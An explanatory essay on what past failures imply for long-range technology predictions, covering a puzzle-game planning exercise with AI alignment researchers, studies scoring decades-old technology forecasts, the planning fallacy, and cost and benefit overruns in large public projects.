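# What past forecasting failures imply for long-range predictions about technology

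## What was inferred from failed plans, and what was the objection?

In a track-record argument, someone judges how far to trust a new forecast or plan by how earlier ones turned out. Such arguments are common in disputes about the distant future of technology, where nobody can check a claim directly and past performance is often the only evidence available. They are awkward to use because people on opposite sides can cite the same failures.

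The criticized claims include forecasts, plans and catastrophe arguments. A forecast is a prediction about a future event, and a long-range forecast concerns a date ten or more years ahead, for example that fusion plants will supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2050. A plan is a proposed course of action together with the claim that it will achieve its goal, for example that a government will pay for four reactor designs and one of them will feed the national grid by 2045. A catastrophe argument is an argument from general premises, rather than observed cases, that a technology will lead to disaster. One well-known example is that a machine able to copy itself out of ordinary matter would multiply without limit, so whoever builds one will destroy the biosphere.

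### The Baba Is You exercise

A 2024 dispute over a puzzle game illustrates the difficulty simply. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (Raemon, 2024) describes a workshop exercise tried on people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Raemon, the pen name of Raymond Arnold, published the essay in July on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk. He started from a complaint by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI known for his pessimism about it, that researchers rest their plans on doubtful assumptions and then say that without the assumption everyone is doomed anyway, so they might as well make it.

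The rules of the game Baba Is You appear on the board as blocks of words, and the player changes the rules by pushing the blocks around. Players normally find the solution by trial and error, but Raemon required participants to study a level, write down every step of a complete plan, and give each step a probability before playing. The aim was to succeed on the first attempt. Where participants did not know how part of the level behaved, he advised them to write down two or three guesses. The published instructions, *Exercise*, recommend the activity especially for people who have never played, because they must also work out the basic mechanics without trying them.

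Three junior alignment researchers did this, each alone with Raemon. Each looked at a hard level for a while and decided that it was basically impossible unless some assumption held, one they would not otherwise have found likely. They gave the assumption about a 70% chance of being true, carried out the plan, and failed because it was false. Each then chose a second assumption on the same grounds, and later a third, and failed both times. They again gave estimates of about 70%, though one researcher, remembering that he had just been wrong, came down to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong.

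### How much nine failures are worth

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen: out of a hundred things that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about seventy happen. With eight predictions at 70% and one at 60%, a calibrated group should expect about six to come true. If the nine were also independent, so that the result of one gave no information about the others, the chance that all of them fail is the product of eight factors of 0.3 and one of 0.4:

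0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026, or about 1 in 38,000.

This figure overstates the evidence because the nine predictions were far from independent. Three people made them, each working on one hard level, and someone who misunderstands a level on the first attempt probably still misunderstands it on the second. If each person's three attempts were bound to have the same outcome, there are only three independent observations, and the chance is 0.3³, about 1 in 37. If the three people also shared a source of error, such as the same training or levels that mislead nearly everyone, the chance could be as high as 30%.

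Overconfidence is still the most likely explanation. A participant who said 70% the second time already knew about the first failure and had just learned that he had misunderstood the level, which was a reason to trust his next guess less. Only one of the three lowered his estimate, by ten points.

The count also leaves out some successes. Two of the participants were new to the game, and they had planned and solved the first couple of levels in the same way before reaching the one where they failed. Raemon forgot this when he wrote the essay, added it after a reader asked, and agreed that it weakened the story somewhat. Suppose each newcomer solved two easy levels and would have put 70% on each plan. The record is then four right out of thirteen, and a calibrated forecaster making thirteen independent predictions would do that badly about once in 250 times. That is still a poor record, but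 the figure was 1 in 38,000 before these four attempts were included.

A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurs within that class. The three researchers' plans for hard levels form one reference class, in which the base rate of success is 0 in 9. All their plans, including those for easy levels, form another, in which it is perhaps 4 in 13. Which class is right depends on the purpose of the comparison.

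Other runs of the exercise had mixed results. Raemon's girlfriend tried something similar with another group of young people, who were about 90% sure of their plans and also failed, though Raemon gives no count. He later ran it himself with a group that included more experienced people, several of them pessimists about AI, and thought they did better overall. One person's first plan worked. Another's failed, but that person had given it a suitably low probability. A third, whom he calls Bob, made three attempts at about 50% each and ran into an unforeseen error every time. Three failures at 50% have a 1 in 8 chance, so Bob's estimates were fairly reasonable. But Bob had expected surprises and still failed to foresee where they would come from, which left Bob unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all.

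Experience and pessimism may both have helped the later group do better. Anyone who habitually gives low probabilities will look well calibrated on a task where most plans fail. The later group differed from the first three in both experience and pessimism, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

The participants' reasoning also had some merit. One reader of the essay set it out as a syllogism: the level has a solution; without assumption X it would have none; therefore X. The form is valid, and the first premise is safe in a commercial puzzle game. The participants went wrong on the second premise because they had searched the possibilities much less thoroughly than they believed. Even so, 70% confidence was far too high for a first guess at what they had missed. Another reader, who had beaten the game's final level, reported that after "proving" a puzzle impossible, players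 try all sorts of unlikely things, fewer than one in ten of which work. In AI safety the first premise is doubtful too, since nobody has guaranteed that the problem has a feasible solution. A third reader suggested a harder test, which would include some levels with no solution and ask people either to solve each level or to prove it unsolvable.

### What Raemon concluded

Raemon was most interested in the moment when people said aloud that the level was impossible unless their assumption held, and then rated the assumption as probably true. He called this slipping "sideways into a more convenient world". They had started to treat the plan's need for the assumption as evidence for it. This is narrower than the planning fallacy, the well-documented habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

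On balance, Raemon expected research plans to be harder to judge than puzzle levels. A game's designers build a level to be solvable but also to mislead, which makes it harder than an ordinary problem. But the level also gives the player a small world, a fairly clear question and an unmistakable result, and a long research project offers none of these. Raemon's own calibration practice had not carried over well either. He became good at a quiz-style training game within a couple of hours, but was still miscalibrated when he began to make explicit predictions about matters he cared about.

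So he urged distrust of AI safety plans that depend on convenient assumptions. He directed this warning at theorists, people who experiment on current systems, and people in policy. None of them, he argued, has direct evidence that success in their daily work will matter for an AI far more capable than people. He had more hope for researchers who list their foundational assumptions and ask what they would do if these were false. In warning theorists, he was already questioning one kind of abstract reasoning, but he did not extend the warning to the abstract reasoning behind the fear of catastrophe.

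### The objection

One reader objected that the anecdotes could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Raemon took them to show that planning is hard, so people should distrust plans for alignment. But one could equally take them to show that abstract reasoning about unfamiliar domains is hard, so people should distrust arguments for doom.

According to this symmetry objection, the same record of failures supports opposite conclusions equally well. When someone else pointed out that the difficulty of abstract reasoning also counts against people who expect things to go well by default, the objector agreed, and replied that all such arguments can support many different conclusions depending on what a person already believes. Raemon had drawn only the conclusion that suited one side, which the objector took as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting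 what one already believes.

The objector also disagreed with the advice in Raemon's essay to work backwards from the goal instead of fiddling with whatever was easy to move. In the objector's view, the failed participants seemed to have already reasoned from the goal back to the assumption it required, and they would have made more progress by playing around. The objector said that if the rules allow only one attempt, the most important thing is to find a way to get more. Researchers disagree about whether AI research can follow this advice, because some think that the first serious failure with a very capable system could leave no chance to try again.

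The exercise supports the objection more than its short form suggests. On each attempt, the participants said that the assumption was probably true and that the level had no solution without it. Both judgements were wrong, since the assumption was false and the level did have a solution. The second judgement looks much like a catastrophe argument, in which someone looks at an unfamiliar situation, finds no way out, and concludes that there is none. One can therefore describe the nine failures as cases of undue hope or of undue despair. The match is imperfect, because nobody asked the participants to say how likely the second judgement was to be true. They plainly did not fully believe it, since they kept playing a game they knew to be solvable.

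### Three possible lessons

One can take the failures as a reason to distrust the plan, the warning, or both, and the choice greatly affects the estimated chance of disaster. Suppose someone believes that a new technology will cause a disaster with probability 80% if nobody acts, and that a certain plan would prevent the disaster with probability 80%. If the plan is carried out, the chance of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. Suppose also, for illustration, that distrusting either estimate means lowering it from 80% to 50%.

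| What the person distrusts | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% |
| The plan | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% |
| The warning | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% |

In this example, the same nine failures leave someone who distrusts only the plan four times as worried as someone who distrusts only the warning. Someone who distrusts both is still more worried than before, even though distrusting both sounds neutral.

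Distrusting only the plan makes sense if errors tend to favour whatever the planner needs to be true. All nine probabilities did err in that direction, and some readers made this point in reply to the objector. But this is limited evidence, because Raemon asked for probabilities only on the steps of a plan, and an assumption that a plan depends on can hardly fail in any other direction.

Someone who distrusts only the warning, and not the plan, has to give a different reason for the failure. They have to argue that the participants failed because they reasoned at length about something unfamiliar without any chance to test it, and that people who predict catastrophe do the same. But a plan for a technology that does not yet exist involves the same kind of reasoning, usually with more steps, so it is hard to explain why the argument would not apply to the plan too.

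One participant in the discussion distrusted both the plan and the warning, and said that people do not know. That is consistent, but it leaves open what to believe in the meantime. The drop to 50% in the table was arbitrary. A person who sets both aside has to rely on a base rate from some reference class, and failed attempts at a puzzle game do not show how often new technologies end in disaster.

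## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Earlier technology forecasts are a better reference class for a new one. Several researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened and found hit rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from how they chose and scored the forecasts.

The most famous set of long-range technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright asked a panel to judge all hundred (*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, 2002). Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues scored technology forecasts as part of a project for the US Department of Defense (*An examination of factors affecting accuracy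 in technology forecasts*, 2013). Mullins, a member of that team, later applied the same scoring rule to forecasts that looked ahead ten years or more, and added forecasts about population, the economy, energy and the environment (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). Kott and Perconti took forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer (*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, 2018). In 2022 Arb Research, a small research firm, scored predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

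| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | up to 33 years | eight judges on average rated it good and fulfilled | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300 | 1 to 20 years | the event came within 30% of the horizon, either side of the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 to 36 years | the same rule | about 35% (technology alone 37%) |
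| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 years | a working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Arb Research | several hundred | mostly 30 years or more | graders' judgement | Asimov and Clarke about 50%, Heinlein about 35% |

### How the scoring shapes the result

The 76% and 14% figures measure different skills. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if, by 2020, the system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in service anywhere in the world, even experimentally, so a forecast of a system that appeared in 2005 received the full score. Fye and colleagues required the event to fall inside a window around the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeds only if the event comes between 1997 and 2003.

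Kott and Perconti probably lowered the score by deleting the forecasters' qualifications, so that "X is possible if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". They probably raised it by leaving out statements too vague to assess and by scoring two pairs of contradictory forecasts, since one forecast in such a pair is almost bound to be right. In one pair, one author had said that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others had said that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy another. The ten assessors were all senior civilian scientists of the US Army, and they gave their verdicts two years before the forecasts fell due.

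Albright's judges used a five-point scale, on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. A forecast counted as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. The rule is strict, because a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would average 2.125 and fail. But Mullins scored 32 forecasts from the same Kahn and Wiener book by the window rule and counted 12 (37.5%) as successes, so for that book at least, a different rule gave a fairly similar result.

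The two studies disagree about whether accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. The Defense Department data show a steep fall after ten years, but Mullins, using the same rule, found none: 34% of her ten-year forecasts succeeded, 33% of those for 11 to 20 years, and 36% of those for longer. The rule allows a wider window for more distant forecasts, from six years for a ten-year forecast to eighteen for a thirty-year one, which makes them easier to pass. Both studies used this rule, so it cannot explain why they disagree. The disagreement probably comes from differences in the material. Almost a third of Mullins's forecasts concerned population, which changes slowly, and her client had chosen the source documents partly for their rigour.

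Data from modern forecasting platforms have not settled how accurate long-range forecasts are. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports too many confounding factors for a confident conclusion. In the online discussion *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a former prediction-market trader argued that the answer depends on the subject of the forecast.

Mullins also compared methods and found that forecasts extrapolated from measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, and those based on expert judgement about 16%. However, nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the gap may reflect the weakness of that report rather than of expert judgement in general. The experts' success rate was also below the 21% that Mullins estimated for random dates, so her headline claim that every method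 beat an uninformed guess is wrong. She tested whether any method did significantly worse than random dates, found that none did, and concluded that all did better.

The most consistent pattern is that forecasts about computing and information technology have been more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Kott and Perconti's accuracy scores averaged 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. The 2013 study also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest. Albright suggested that computing forecasts did better because the falling cost and rising power of computers were already visible as steady trends in 1967, but Kott and Perconti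 thought the reasons for the difference were far from obvious.

### Probabilities over 25 years

Unlike these studies, which all score statements as right or wrong, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored probabilities. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various states were to declare and test nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely certain borders were to change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

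The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. As a harder comparison, they calculated the score for giving every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Averaged over the three horizons, that score is about 0.08 for nuclear weapons. Specialists scored 0.034 and the other participants 0.057, so both did better. On borders, always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.13. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so specialist knowledge gave no advantage. Forecasts on both subjects became less accurate at longer horizons, but the error grew two and a half times as fast for borders.

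Well-informed people can sometimes say something useful about events 25 years ahead. It is doubtful how far this extends to technology, because Tetlock deliberately picked things that change slowly, and the 25-year nuclear result depends on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. Participants gave a probability of zero on 65% of all questions, partly because the scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, reports that, given one state that went nuclear within 25 years and one that did not, specialists would have put the higher probability on the right one about 97% of the time, and the other participants 89%. The follow-up's best guess is that participants did well partly because the questions were fairly easy and partly because they were unusually gifted.

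### Why the record teaches so little

Luke Muehlhauser examined this literature for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had commissioned Mullins's study and wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that he could learn little from the literature and gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true early if wide access means thousands of people, but well after 1991 if it means billions.

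By contrast, a 1972 forecast was precise, predicting that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The observatory at Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 that year and 380 around 2005. The forecast was clearly slightly too high, but whether it counts as a hit still depends on the rule. It failed if read literally but succeeded under the 30% window, which allows a 28-year forecast to be off by more than eight years either way.

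Even precise forecasts can be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics. One forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The team extracted 761 forecasts clear enough to assess but could verify only 435.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and nobody recorded how well a simple method, such as extending a trend line, would have done on the same questions. They often had little incentive to be accurate, since no one planned to check. Some in the field do not regard accuracy as the main aim. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), for example, holds that a forecast can be successful without being accurate.

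Hardly anyone assigned forecasting methods at random, so when one method does better than another, as in Mullins's comparison, the cause is usually unclear. Muehlhauser's last reason is that old forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to judge today. Open Philanthropy's staff had trained in calibration and knew Tetlock's earlier results, which should help them. But they wrote their forecasts quickly, often in vague terms and without a clear base rate.

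### What a 50% hit rate means

The missing confidence levels and the missing comparisons are the most serious problems, because a hit rate has no clear meaning without them. Suppose someone makes a hundred forecasts and fifty come true. If they had given each forecast a 50% probability, they were well calibrated and their Brier score is 0.25. If they had given the same forecasts a 90% probability each, they were badly overconfident and their score is 0.41.

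The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. Getting fifty of the hundred predictions right is remarkable if informed people at the time would have expected only ten to come true, but poor if they would have expected eighty. Anybody can raise their hit rate by making safe predictions, and some of Heinlein's correct ones were safe, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. He also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would have conquered it.

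A 50% success rate is better than chance when people make up their own predictions. Most specific statements about the technology of the next thirty years are false, so someone who wrote them down at random would be right much less than half the time. Comparing 50% with a coin toss works when the possible answers are fixed in advance, as when someone must say whether a president will still be in office on a certain date.

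Unusually, Kahn and Wiener gave some idea of how confident they were. They wrote that for each item on the list one could find responsible opinion giving it a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, or only that they thought most of them fairly likely. Muehlhauser (2017) settled the question using a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener gave these even odds, "give or take a factor of five", which is a probability between 1 in 6 and 5 in 6. If they thought the hundred were likelier than that, they must have given each a probability above 83%. About 45 came true. Muehlhauser called this extreme overconfidence, which seems right unless Kahn and Wiener chose their words more loosely than he assumed. But nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge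 the same hundred items, so we can't tell whether 45 was a good or bad result for such a list.

### "Fine" or "poor"?

The writers Holden Karnofsky and Dan Luu have read records of this kind very differently. Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy when he asked Arb Research to score predictions by the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He had a stake in the result because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. He chose the Big Three to avoid selecting people who were famous for having been right, and he excluded their fiction. Arb collected about a third of their nonfiction, extracted the predictions and rated the difficulty of each, from things already generally known to things no existing trend suggested.

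Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive because about half his predictions were right and many of them were detailed and not obvious. He found Clarke's correct predictions less impressive and Heinlein's record bad. Overall, he thought the three looked "fine". He added that these were casual remarks by entertainers, and that people who spend months weighing evidence and stating probabilities should do better. He may be right, but this is a guess, and Kahn and Wiener were professionals who drew on five years of their institute's work.

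Luu, a software engineer, began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He rated the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions 3% accurate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon's 10%. Several others had made predictions that were too few or too vague to rate. For contrast, he added people he remembered as good predictors. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by making conservative predictions and betting against rash ones. Luu concluded that the futurists' record was poor. He thought they applied a few big ideas to every subject and never seriously examined their past errors, whereas the good predictors knew their subjects in depth.

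Luu and Karnofsky were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether predictions about the distant future are so hopeless that people should ignore them, and a hit rate of 35 to 50% on fairly hard questions is enough to show that they aren't. Luu wanted to know whose methods deserve to be relied on, which is a stricter test because the reasoning matters as well as the result. For example, he gave Dixon little credit for correctly predicting that people would back up their data online, because Dixon's reason was that doing it at home would take thousands of floppy disks, although larger removable disks were already common.

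They do disagree about Kurzweil, whose record Karnofsky placed between "mediocre" and "fine".

### Kurzweil: 86% or 7%

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that of 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. Luu graded the list Diamandis had cited, using the version online at the time, and put the figure at 7%.

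The 12 near misses explain little of this gap, because Diamandis's figure drops only to 78% without them. Most of it must come from how generously each grader read the remaining predictions. An example that Mullins uses for another purpose shows how much such readings can differ. A forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then failed. When a prediction mentions a device without saying how many people will use it, a generous grader can take it to mean that the device will exist, while a strict one can take it to mean that the device will be commonplace.

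Luu also accused Kurzweil of rounding facts up in his own favour. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink as they aged. Luu put the actual growth at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had changed his predicted date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in the 15 years since the 2001 forecast. Luu found the same problem in Kurzweil's computer forecasts. Kurzweil had drawn a curve through past chip performance and predicted that growth would keep accelerating, when engineers in the industry generally expected the fastest growth to end soon.

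Trend extrapolation was nevertheless the best method in Mullins's comparison. Both findings can be true if extrapolation works when forecasters extend a measured trend for a limited time, but fails when they assume the trend will speed up or never stop.

Luu's evaluation is open to several objections. He was the only grader, and for Kaku he scored only the first part of one book. His sample consists of people who became famous for bold visions, which is a reason to expect a low hit rate, and he admitted that picking the good predictors from memory could introduce bias. Most importantly, he had no measure of difficulty either. Caplan's 100% and Kurzweil's 7% are not comparable if Caplan mostly bet that unlikely things would not happen. Karnofsky was more lenient towards Kurzweil partly because Kurzweil's predictions were unusually bold and contrarian and included some notable hits.

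These replies somewhat weaken the ranking of individuals, but they do not justify the 86% figure. A person who relied on that figure would have expected about six of every seven predictions to come true, however difficult the questions were. On a strict reading, about one in fourteen did.

### Feasibility, timing and social effects

A forecast can be wrong because the thing is impossible, because it comes earlier or later than predicted, or because people use it differently than the forecaster expected. A single hit rate mixes these errors together. Three of the four worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list illustrate the difference. They expected people to hibernate for months or years, which nobody has managed and which may or may not be possible. They expected cheap and effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles, and were wrong in large part because such defence is not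 cheap. They also expected people to excavate and mine with nuclear explosives. This was feasible, since both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested it by 1967, but it never became acceptable.

Muehlhauser tracked down many old predictions and gave his impression of their errors in *Futurism's Track Record*. He thought established opinion had almost always greatly underestimated what would become technically possible, while futurists had judged feasibility much better but had often expected things too early. He also thought hardly anyone had been good at predicting a technology's long-term social effects or which workable inventions would sell.

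He presented these as impressions and said that a systematic survey would be nice but expensive. For technologies whose feasibility is still unsettled, he treated whichever side educated opinion was moving towards as probably right. On artificial general intelligence, for instance, he counted the trend of opinion since 1955 in favour of the early believers. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a conclusion that established opinion is usually wrong about feasibility should not depend on later established opinion.

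The systematic studies provide a partial check. Kott and Perconti's study is the most relevant to feasibility because they asked only whether a system had been shown to work, not whether any army had bought it. Their 76% accuracy figure suggests that informed people can judge fairly well what engineers will be able to build in 20 to 30 years, but they did not score established opinion.

The evidence on timing seems to contradict Muehlhauser, but it leaves out forecasts that have not come true. Fye and colleagues found errors in both directions equally common, and so did Mullins. When the events predicted by the RAND experts did happen, they came on average about six years before the predicted date. A timing error can be measured only for an event that has happened, so Mullins's comparison covers only the 236 of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis that had been fulfilled at any date.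 Any technology among the other 187 was either impossible or still to come, so its forecaster had been too optimistic. Including these cases would shift the balance towards Muehlhauser's view, but nobody can say by how much. Some of the inventions in the RAND report also seem to have existed already, including what looks like the bazooka, which dates from 1942, so some of the six-year gap may come from misreading what the experts meant.

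The evidence on forecasts of technology's social effects is mostly anecdotal. Dixon noticed in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* gave the example of airships. For two centuries writers predicted how airships would change war and travel, and nearly all were wrong, because the outcome depended on details such as frame strength and wind drag.

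Other readers brought up inventions that forecasters had failed to predict at all, which none of the hit rates includes. One named home computers, the web and antibiotics. Another answered that Murray Leinster had described networked home computers in a 1946 story, and a third replied that magazines had printed so much science fiction that some story would fit almost any later invention. Kott and Perconti regarded such omissions as perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, because a weapon that nobody foresaw can matter as much to an army as a predicted one that never arrived.

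## Why do long-term plans fall short of their forecasts?

Planners have an advantage over forecasters because they can work to make their predictions come true. Even so, their plans tend to take longer, cost more and deliver less than they expected. These errors include both noise, which scatters in both directions and largely cancels out over many plans, and bias, which remains because it leans one way.

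Long-term plans fall short of their forecasts for at least three reasons. Planners focus on their own plan and neglect comparable cases. Promoters understate the difficulties to win approval. And anyone who picks the best-looking of several plans will tend to pick one they have overestimated, even if nobody was careless or dishonest.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Department of Defense that they published as a paper in 1979. They had noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take, even after missing many deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people also make the error when they are penalized for underestimating.

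Kahneman and Tversky distinguished an internal approach to planning, in which the planner works through the parts of the job, from an external approach, in which the planner looks at how long similar projects took. The internal approach gives low estimates because a plan needs every one of its parts to hold. A builder finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather stays normal. If there are ten possible disturbances, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The project will probably be late even though each disturbance is unlikely. Planners who add a safety margin rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their original estimate.

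Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 Canadian psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Only 30% of the whole group met their best estimate. Fewer than half met the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as poorly as possible.

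In a second study, 104 students chose tasks they meant to finish within a week. For academic work, they were on average 74% sure they would finish by the dates they predicted, and they met 37% of those dates. Students who had heard beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic, so the students were probably not just trying to look good.

In the third study, students spoke their thoughts aloud as they estimated when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of these thoughts were plans for doing the work, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned possible obstacles. When explaining why they had finished an earlier task late, the students gave more temporary and task-specific causes than they gave for a friend's lateness. Raemon's puzzle players may have done something similar when they moved from one failed assumption to the next with little loss of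 confidence.

In the fourth study, 123 students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. Some first recalled how early they had finished similar assignments, which did not remove their optimistic bias. Others also had to describe how they could end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. This second group predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% of them finished by their predicted date, compared with 29% of students given no such instructions. Yet their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the students without instructions. The overall bias disappeared because the exercise made enough students too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic.

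A fifth study asked other students to predict when someone else would finish the tutorial. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the work predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Many of the observers relied on the other person's past record, which was misleading because students remembered usually finishing about one day before a deadline but finished this task several days before it. So outsiders who look at past cases are not always more accurate, and they can be biased towards pessimism.

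*Backward planning*, a later study of the same problem, lists research in which people underestimated how long many kinds of personal, academic and work-related tasks would take. Most of these tasks are short, however, and a thesis that runs three weeks late is weak evidence about a thirty-year plan. For larger undertakings, the best evidence comes from construction.

### How large projects turn out

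In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the statistician Dirk Bester compared the costs and benefits of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries with the estimates officials had used when they decided to build. They had cost data for 1,603 of the projects and benefit data for 786, but both for only 327. They adjusted costs for inflation and measured benefits in the first year of operation, for example as the number of passengers on a new railway.

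| Type of project | Average cost compared with estimate | Average benefit compared with estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | +96% | −11% |
| Rail | +40% | −34% |
| Tunnels | +36% | −19% |
| Power plants | +36% | −6% |
| Roads | +24% | −4% |
| All eight types | +39% | −6% |

(The paper's text gives 85% for dams instead of 96%.) On average, planners did not overestimate costs or underestimate benefits for any of the eight project types, which also include bridges, buildings and bus lines. Their estimates did not improve over the 86 years of data.

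Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that planners typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200%, depending on the type of project. The averages in the table suggest a smaller error for roads, which make up more than half of the cost sample. Their costs averaged 1.24 times the estimate and their benefits 0.96 times, which implies that planners overstated the ratio by about 29%. An average of individual ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but 29% is well below Flyvbjerg and Bester's range.

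Flyvbjerg has since built a larger database, which he and the journalist Dan Gardner used in their book *How Big Things Get Done*. The Wall Street Journal's *'How Big Things Get Done' Review* (2023) reports that it covers more than 16,000 public and private projects. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and Gardner wrote that nearly 48% of the projects met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% met both and delivered the expected benefits.

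The last figure, one project in 200, is the share of projects that had no shortfall of any kind. It doesn't measure how badly projects go, although people often quote it that way. It is also surprisingly low. It implies that only one in seventeen of the projects that met budget and schedule also delivered the expected benefits, although roads, bridges and buildings in the 2021 sample came within 4% of their forecast benefits on average. A strict pass mark could explain part of this, if a railway that carries 1% fewer passengers than planned counts as a failure.

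Because 48% of projects meet their budgets while the average overrun is large, a minority must go very badly wrong. Extreme cost overruns were far more common in Flyvbjerg and Bester's sample than they would be under a bell curve. Someone judging a new plan should therefore expect a moderate overrun and allow for a small chance of an enormous one.

### Honest optimism and deliberate understatement

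*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) separates optimism bias, which is an honest mistake, from strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters knowingly understate costs or overstate benefits to get their project approved. A low estimate looks the same in either case.

Flyvbjerg and Bester describe a conversation with the head of a large infrastructure company about an over-budget high-speed railway. He blamed delays, unexpected geology and rising prices. They replied that all of these are common on such projects, so the real cause was that his company had assumed they would not happen. They did not claim to know whether it had done so out of optimism or on purpose.

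Court cases show that some misrepresentation is deliberate. Executives responsible for two nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about costs and completion dates. But prosecutors pursue only the worst cases, so convictions cannot show how common the practice is. The lack of improvement over 86 years fits both explanations. Promoters who gain from low estimates have no reason to improve, but the Canadian students, who had little to gain by lying, did not learn from their own lateness either.

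Better information about past projects can correct an honest mistake, but a promoter who wants a low estimate will look for a way round that information. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore also propose independent audits, and rewards and penalties for forecasters based on their accuracy.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even if every planner is honest and every estimate is unbiased, the chosen plan will still fall short of its forecast on average, because picking the plan with the highest estimated value favors plans whose value was overestimated.

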